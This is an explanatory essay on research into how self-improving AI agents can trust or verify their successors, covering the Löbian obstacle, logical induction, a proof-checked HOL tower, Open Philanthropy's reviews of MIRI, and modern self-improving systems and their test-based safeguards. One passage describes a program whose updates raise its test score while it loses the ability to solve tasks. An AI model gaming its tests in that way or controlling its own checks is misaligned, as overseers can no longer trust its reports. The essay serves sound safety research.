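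A commenter on the post objected that an agent should not always imitate its copy. Suppose a perfect predictor told the agent that it was about to take some action. If the agent reasoned that the action must be safe because all its actions are safe, the predictor could get it to do anything. The commenter concluded that trust has to be well founded, meaning that some version of the agent must have checked each decision. The post's author then specified that the copy must have made its decision without imitating anyone. This also explains what goes wrong with the button, where every agent in the line relies on the next and none of them checks the decision.

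### Probabilities instead of proofs

If proof causes the trouble, an agent could use probabilities instead, but new evidence can overturn a judgment of probability, while a proof remains valid whatever the agent learns later. In the discussion of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a defender of the draft gave this as the reason the suggester-verifier design does not work for agents that maximize expected utility.

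In 2013 the post *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* introduced Christiano's approach, which assigns probabilities to sentences, including sentences about those same probabilities. A reasoner using it can know its own probabilities to any desired precision, but not exactly. In 2014 Fallenstein showed that the approach runs into the procrastination paradox in almost the same form as proof-based systems do. When the workshop ended, nobody knew whether the approach also ran into the Löbian obstacle. The approach is also not computationally feasible.

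Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues introduced in 2016, is a computable method for assigning probabilities to logical sentences and improving them over time. It requires that no bettor with limited computing time can make unlimited profits by betting at these probabilities while risking only a limited sum. The method has a form of self-trust. Roughly, if a logical inductor supposes that it will later give a sentence a probability above 70%, it now gives the sentence a probability of at least about 70%. This holds only in the limit, and the theorem gives no bound on how soon the errors become small. The theorem also covers only beliefs, while an agent approving a successor must judge what the successor will do.

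In *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, Demski and Garrabrant put Vingean reflection under "robust delegation". That category also includes the problem of how people can hand their goals to an AI.

As of 2025, Demski and two coauthors had still not combined logical induction with a satisfactory decision theory. They favor updateless decision theory, in which an agent takes the action it would have chosen to commit to before seeing any evidence. But a logical inductor's earliest beliefs are a poor basis for lasting commitments, because it has had little time to compute and those beliefs are nearly arbitrary. Demski and coauthors also expect any realistic theorem to cover only some self-modifications. An agent cannot learn from experience whether a permanent change was good, because it will never have seen all the consequences.

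### Formal work from 2024 to 2026

In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Ahrenbach (2024) tried to block the proof of Löb's theorem. That proof uses positive introspection, the principle that an agent who believes something also believes that it believes it. Ahrenbach showed that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent if agents can consider sentences about themselves, and proposed two logics that omit the principle. A proof-based agent cannot omit it, because checking a proof is mechanical and any sufficiently strong theory can reason about the process.

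A more basic problem with the proposal is that Halbach's derivation of the contradiction does not use positive introspection. It needs only self-reference, the principle that whatever an agent knows is true, and the rule that the agent knows everything the logic proves. Ahrenbach's logics keep the principle and the rule, and Ahrenbach insists that a humanlike agent must be able to consider self-referential sentences. Such an agent could consider "I do not know this sentence", and the contradiction would return.

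Another approach is to keep the proof checker outside the system that changes. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes a programming language whose programs can change how the language works, provided that each change comes with a proof. In one example, a change makes the expression (2 3 4) mean 2 × 3 × 4, while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. The checker accepts this change because the proof shows that existing programs will behave as before. It rejects a change that would double every numerical result, since no such proof exists. The system never has to prove that the checker is sound, but people have to trust the checker. The system also cannot replace the checker with a better one by itself.

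*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) uses simulation instead. It describes a theoretical program that runs its own source code for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result and modifies the code. The program doesn't need to prove its own soundness, but it can simulate a smarter successor only as far as its own computing time allows.

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) proved that no automatic gate for updates can always reach a decision, accept every real improvement and reject everything else. To prove this, they constructed an update that runs the gate on itself, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. Adding randomness to the gate does not remove this limit.

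A gate that requires proofs in a sound system never accepts a bad update, but Moser and colleagues showed that it must miss infinitely many good ones. If it missed only finitely many, a computer could list all the real improvements by listing what the system proves, and no computer can list them all. For example, an update may be an improvement because the old version runs forever, but no finite observation can confirm that the old version will never stop. This limitation is separate from the Löbian obstacle and remains even if nobody ever replaces the gate.

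### From toy agents to real ones

In the 2013 discussion of tiling agents, one critic thought there might be 10<sup>10</sup> equally plausible models of future AI and doubted that work on a single one would ever matter. The draft's defender replied that a precise model lets people state precisely what it lacks. Later work supports this reply, since researchers could describe failures as specific as the notebook and imitation problems only because they had specific agents to test. That work does not show how likely real systems are to resemble those agents, which the critic had also questioned.

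A consistent theory of the relevant kind cannot prove its own soundness, but the successors a proof-based agent rejects may still be safe. The procrastination paradox is more plausibly relevant beyond proof-based agents than the Löbian obstacle, because the informal argument does not involve proof and Fallenstein found the same failure in a probabilistic system. However, the button example depends on a goal with no deadline, and a small penalty for delay would remove the argument for waiting.

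The positive theorems guarantee only that a successor does well according to the agent's definition of expected utility. The proof is equally valid if that definition leaves out something important. Moser and colleagues give an example that involves no self-reference or deception. A program solves ten tasks correctly, but too slowly to finish any within a test's time limit, so it scores 0. Each update makes the program fast on one more task and causes it to fail on another. After five updates, it scores 5 but can solve only five of the tasks. An agent that defined utility as the test score could have proved that each update was an improvement.

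## What an implementation, expert reviews and later AI have shown

Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, began to test whether the mechanisms described in the theorems on self-trust can be built, which the theorems do not show. They implemented model polymorphism in a theorem prover, a program that helps people write mathematical proofs and checks every step. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Fallenstein thought that researchers who did only theory might misjudge where the engineering difficulties lay. Fallenstein and Kumar did encounter difficulties that earlier theory had not made obvious, mainly because statements in HOL can apply to many types of object at once.

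### A tower of checkers

HOL, short for higher-order logic, is both a logic and a family of theorem provers based on it. To let HOL reason about its own proofs, Fallenstein and Kumar used a copy of the logic defined within HOL, called inner HOL. Kumar and three colleagues had already proved that whatever inner HOL proves is true under every interpretation that satisfies its axioms. Fallenstein and Kumar added a program that takes a statement, constructs one such interpretation, and proves that under it the statement means the same in inner HOL as in the outer logic. So if inner HOL proves the statement, the statement is true.

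By Gödel's theorem, this step requires an extra assumption in outer HOL. Fallenstein and Kumar assume that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. This is an infinite size so large that neither collecting all the subsets of a smaller set nor merging a smaller number of smaller sets produces a set of that size. Proofs in inner HOL can't use the same assumption, so repeating the step requires another, larger cardinal. A system that assumes n + 1 nested cardinals can trust proofs that assume n. Each successor in this tower therefore assumes one cardinal fewer than its maker, much like in the descending chain of theories.

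Model polymorphism replaces the fixed number with a variable. Fallenstein and Kumar's example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can install new versions of itself. It could require every update to keep the same replacement mechanism, but then the mechanism could never improve. A more flexible system would accept any update that comes with a proof that it is safe, even one with a new mechanism for accepting later updates.

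Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, and any later versions it permits, behave safely for t updates. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Before installing v, the system demands a proof that, for every t, Safe(t, v) holds if there are t nested cardinals.
2. From the existence of this proof, the system may conclude that Safe(t, v) holds if there are t + 1 nested cardinals.
3. Installing v uses up one update. If the current system is safe until then, and every version it may install is safe for t updates, the current system is safe for t + 1.
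4. The current system is therefore safe for t + 1 updates if there are t + 1 nested cardinals, which is the same standard it sets for its successors.

The extra cardinal and the used-up update cancel out, so successors don't have to rely on ever weaker theories. To trust the system, people must still assume that the nested cardinals exist for every t. This follows from a stronger assumption that is not uncommon in set theory.

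The grantmaker Open Philanthropy commissioned an outside expert to assess the work. *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) includes the assessment. The reviewer wrote that this was, to their knowledge, the first system to support an arbitrarily deep tower of such reasoning in a general-purpose theorem prover, and guessed that about 20 people in the world had the background to immediately start a similar project.

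The same reviewer noted that Fallenstein and Kumar had not worked through any actual case of self-updating software, so the approach might still fail at scale in ways that are hard to predict. They had also defined what counts as a proof in inner HOL but, as far as the reviewer could tell, had not written a program within HOL to check such proofs. The operating system in the example would need to run such a checker on every update.

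An Open Philanthropy advisor suggested two easier solutions. An agent could start with enough extra axioms for any finite number of generations, or it could improve separate modules that each had to keep some weak guarantee. Soares replied that MIRI had tried a modular approach and quickly found it did not help. He agreed that the first solution helps in a sense, but said MIRI had no plan to run agents of this kind. It wanted to learn why the best available models of abstract reasoning fail when they refer to themselves. He said the practical aim of the HOL work was to nudge experts in program verification toward tools for systems that change.

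Kumar led a follow-up project to build toy agents that use model polymorphism in a simple environment called Botworld. Kumar told Creighton (2019, *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI*) that proving a theorem about several steps of self-reflection had been a massive undertaking. The team had built much of the infrastructure and had a better idea of what building a prototype agent would take. A machine checked the central step, which confirms that it works, but Kumar did not report a finished agent that used it.

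### Open Philanthropy's review

The HOL paper was one of five results that Open Philanthropy examined in 2016 when deciding how much to give MIRI. MIRI chose the five from its previous 18 months of research, favoring work by newer staff at Open Philanthropy's request. The other four dealt with logical uncertainty. Technical advisors Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei took part in the review. Open Philanthropy also commissioned external reviews from seven computer science professors and one graduate student. Daniel Dewey, a program officer, separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda and its relevance to safety.

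Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress and that the agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research it might fund. It called the second conclusion "particularly tentative", and some advisors thought that versions of the research could be very valuable if done well. Most reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, though the HOL paper was a notable exception. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisors thought a supervised student would have achieved substantially more.

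These judgments are better evidence about the papers than about the agenda. Only one external reviewer assessed the HOL paper, because Open Philanthropy had trouble finding anyone with the right background. No external reviewer saw the fifth result, logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up and wanted to keep confidential. Christiano, who had thought about these topics longest, was also the advisor most inclined to be optimistic about MIRI's work.

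Soares recorded his expectations before the reviews. The published reviews cover the HOL paper and two papers on logical uncertainty, *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*.

| Paper | Soares's forecast for external reviews | What the external reviewers wrote |
|---|---|---|
| HOL paper | 10% good, 65% middling, 25% bad | An important milestone, very well written, but without a case study |
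| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% good, 60% middling, 20% bad | One did not find the results particularly interesting; the other was "not extremely impressed" |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 8% good, 57% middling, 35% bad | One found problems in the main proof; the other thought it added very little |

Soares had expected some reviewers to dismiss the HOL paper as an attempt to do what Gödel had shown to be impossible, but the reviewer understood how it stayed within Gödel's limits. He had also said he would be quite surprised if anyone called the *Asymptotic Convergence* result incorrect. A reviewer did find problems with it but suspected that the proof could be repaired, and MIRI published clarifications.

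MIRI had predicted that, without much more discussion, reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress. If so, the lukewarm reviews are weak evidence about progress on the agenda. But the prediction would have been just as likely to come true if the program were failing, so its accuracy doesn't count in the agenda's favor.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000. It decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. Its reasons for still making a grant were that its own assessment might be wrong, that few people worked on these risks, that MIRI had described the alignment problem in depth as early as 2001, and that MIRI's staff deserved something for the time they had spent on the review.

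In 2017 Open Philanthropy renewed and increased its support to $3.75 million over three years. The main new evidence was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher whom it considered outstanding. Open Philanthropy had also made more grants in AI safety by then, so a large one to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement. It was still skeptical of MIRI's research, given most of its advisors' opinions and arguments. But it had stronger reasons than before to think the research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable, which can justify a grant even if the research will probably achieve little.

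### Dewey's assessment

In 2017, Dewey agreed with MIRI that existing theories of ideal reasoning are unsatisfactory, and that some design mistakes in an advanced system could be catastrophic and impossible to correct. He thought the best argument for highly reliable agent design was its value as basic science, because people who can't say how a system should reason will make many mistakes in building it, and because fundamental research has often uncovered important truths that nobody could have predicted.

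Dewey's main doubt was whether the results would apply to the first advanced systems. MIRI's program sought complete descriptions of good reasoning, derived from axioms. He had found no case where such a description helped anyone design a real AI system or fix a problem in one. AIXI and Solomonoff's theory of prediction come close to what MIRI wanted, but neither seemed to have been applicable to real systems. Two accomplished researchers did tell him that AIXI had inspired their work.

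Dewey also gave weight to the program's lack of strong supporters among AI researchers. MIRI's unusual style and its distance from universities might explain this. He believed something similar had happened with its work on decision theory, which he considered a significant advance in philosophy even though few philosophers had taken it up. But the reviewers had mostly described the technical papers accurately and thoughtfully, which he would not expect if they had simply misunderstood them. Other parts of MIRI's agenda, such as corrigibility, had attracted more interest.

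Because of these two doubts, Dewey put the chance that a mature version of the program would significantly help people build aligned AI at about 20% if little other alignment research took place, and about 10% once he allowed for other research. He favored instead training systems directly to reason in ways that match human demonstrations or win human approval. Such a system could reach a harmful decision only through a series of steps that people endorsed. It would not need to copy human judgment perfectly, because even a rough grasp of what people want is enough to rule out killing them.

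Dewey still wanted some of MIRI's work to continue. Few others would do it or fund it, and he respected the researchers who disagreed with him too much to put his credence near 1%. His figures are one informed person's judgment, and he expected parts of his assessment to be wrong.

Soares answered that he was worried about early design choices that look minor but make everything built on them hard to align. He did not expect every small bug in an advanced system to be catastrophic. He compared such choices to the decision in the early 1970s to mark the end of text in the C programming language with a special character instead of storing its length. That decision was still a major source of security flaws decades later. He thought that a careful team that failed would most likely be unable to build general intelligence at all, or would see that its system was misaligned and not know how to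 fix it.

### The disagreement over priorities

Soares thought MIRI and the advisors had different priorities mainly because they disagreed about how hard alignment is without a principled understanding of a system's reasoning, and about whether basic research could change which kind of advanced AI came first. The change he had in mind was as large as the shift from expert systems, which follow rules written by people, to deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data. He thought both sides agreed that, by default, people would probably not have a strong principled understanding of the first advanced AI systems.

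Later events count against Soares's view about changing the course of AI, since the systems that followed came from deep learning. In a 2024 newsletter, MIRI reported that the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected and made them more pessimistic. How difficult alignment will be remains an open question. As Soares expected, people have been able to build capable systems without the understanding he wanted, but deep learning's success does not show that they can align much smarter ones.

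### How AI systems are now improved

In 2016, Open Philanthropy's advisors strongly agreed that the agenda was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI by 2036. Transformative AI is, roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Ten years later, this looks likely to happen, since the most capable AI systems are built with deep learning and already do skilled work in fields such as programming and scientific research.

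AI also helps to build its successors. In an early example from 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which repeatedly changes programs and tests the results, sped up a calculation used to train Gemini, the company's main family of models. This cut Gemini's training time by about 1%. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that self-improving agents are moving from research prototypes into use. It still describes fully open-ended self-improvement as a grand challenge, and notes that current systems work within goals and safety rules that people set.

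Published systems that improve themselves rely on tests to decide which changes to keep. Ren and colleagues survey agents that update either a trained model or the software around it, such as its prompts, memory and tools. When an agent rewrites its own software, the usual safeguard is to adopt the new version only if it passes a set of checks, including tests of whether old abilities still work.

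The Darwin Gödel Machine is named after Schmidhuber's proof-based design, but it tests changes to its own code on programming problems instead of proving that they are improvements. It keeps an archive of versions and can develop several lines of descent at once. The Huxley–Gödel Machine estimates how well a version's descendants will perform, so it can favor a version that does worse today but seems likely to lead to better ones. These systems evaluate successors in the abstract, as the Vingean principle requires, but they use statistics instead of proof.

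Ren and colleagues, citing Fallenstein and Soares, say a core challenge of recursive self-improvement is how a weaker system can reliably reason about more capable successors. Their practical advice does not rest on the theorems. They recommend treating a self-improving agent as untrusted code and separating the part that proposes changes from the part that accepts them, because an agent that does both can confirm its own mistakes. The tests may become stricter over time, but the agent should not control them. People should repeat the safety tests after any change to the trained model, since training can discard rare but important ways of recovering from errors.

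This separation resembles the suggester-verifier, except that a test covers only the cases someone thought to include, while a proof covers every case its definitions describe. The survey is good evidence about published research but weaker evidence about the leading companies, which may check new models in unpublished ways. Still, it describes no current self-improving agent that adopts changes only after proving them safe, which fits Dewey's doubt about whether the theory would apply.

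The agenda's rule was to work on problems that people could not safely leave to machines. AI systems now help to build their successors, so in practice the rule has to apply to narrower tasks. Proving theorems, the heavy work that slowed Kumar's team, is now among the easier tasks to delegate, because a reliable checker will reject a bad proof whoever wrote it. Checking proofs and running tests can't establish whether the theorem defines "safe" correctly or whether the test suite omits the failure that matters. People need to keep those judgments, and the final decision to accept a successor, at least until they have good grounds for trusting a machine with them. The people deciding may then be less capable than the system they are judging, like the first agent in Vingean reflection.

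### What became of the research program

After 2017 MIRI diversified away from agent foundations, although Scott Garrabrant, Abram Demski and others there continued to work on related problems. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) describes a change of strategy after 2022, toward public writing, media appearances and research on AI policy. Two months later MIRI (2024) was campaigning to shut down frontier AI development, and announced that the Agent Foundations team would leave at the end of June and continue as independent researchers. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, posted that August, abramdemski (2024) wrote that MIRI had "eliminated" the team as part of its change of strategy.

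One reader of MIRI's announcement could see why the team no longer fitted an organization that campaigned for a pause, but argued that MIRI should still support research on the problems that have to be solved before development resumes, since the point of a pause is to use the extra time. The team's departure shows what MIRI had come to consider urgent. It is weak evidence that the research had failed, because an organization that expects little time may drop work it still considers valuable.

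Demski has continued to work on Vingean reflection outside MIRI. In spring 2025 he mentored four people on the subject, two of whom, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport, coauthored *Understanding Trust*. The group kept meeting weekly afterward, according to Demski's *Understanding Trust Project Update*.

In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski explains why reflective oracles do not solve the problem, although they succeed mathematically. Christiano, Fallenstein and Jessica Taylor had developed these oracles, which let an idealized agent form beliefs about agents like itself by allowing a computation to look ahead to the output of any computation, including itself. Such an agent could easily trust its successor because it could foresee everything the successor would do, but real agents lack this foresight.

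Demski's newer project applies the question to people and AI. In a research program run by MATS, which pairs new researchers with mentors, he proposed modeling human scientific and philosophical progress as one logical inductor and AI progress as another, then asking when one should trust the other (MATS, *Abram Demski*). A later version of the page adds the hope that the theory will eventually yield advice for engineers who build language models. Demski is also trying to guess what that advice will be, so that researchers can test ideas on today's systems before the theory is finished.
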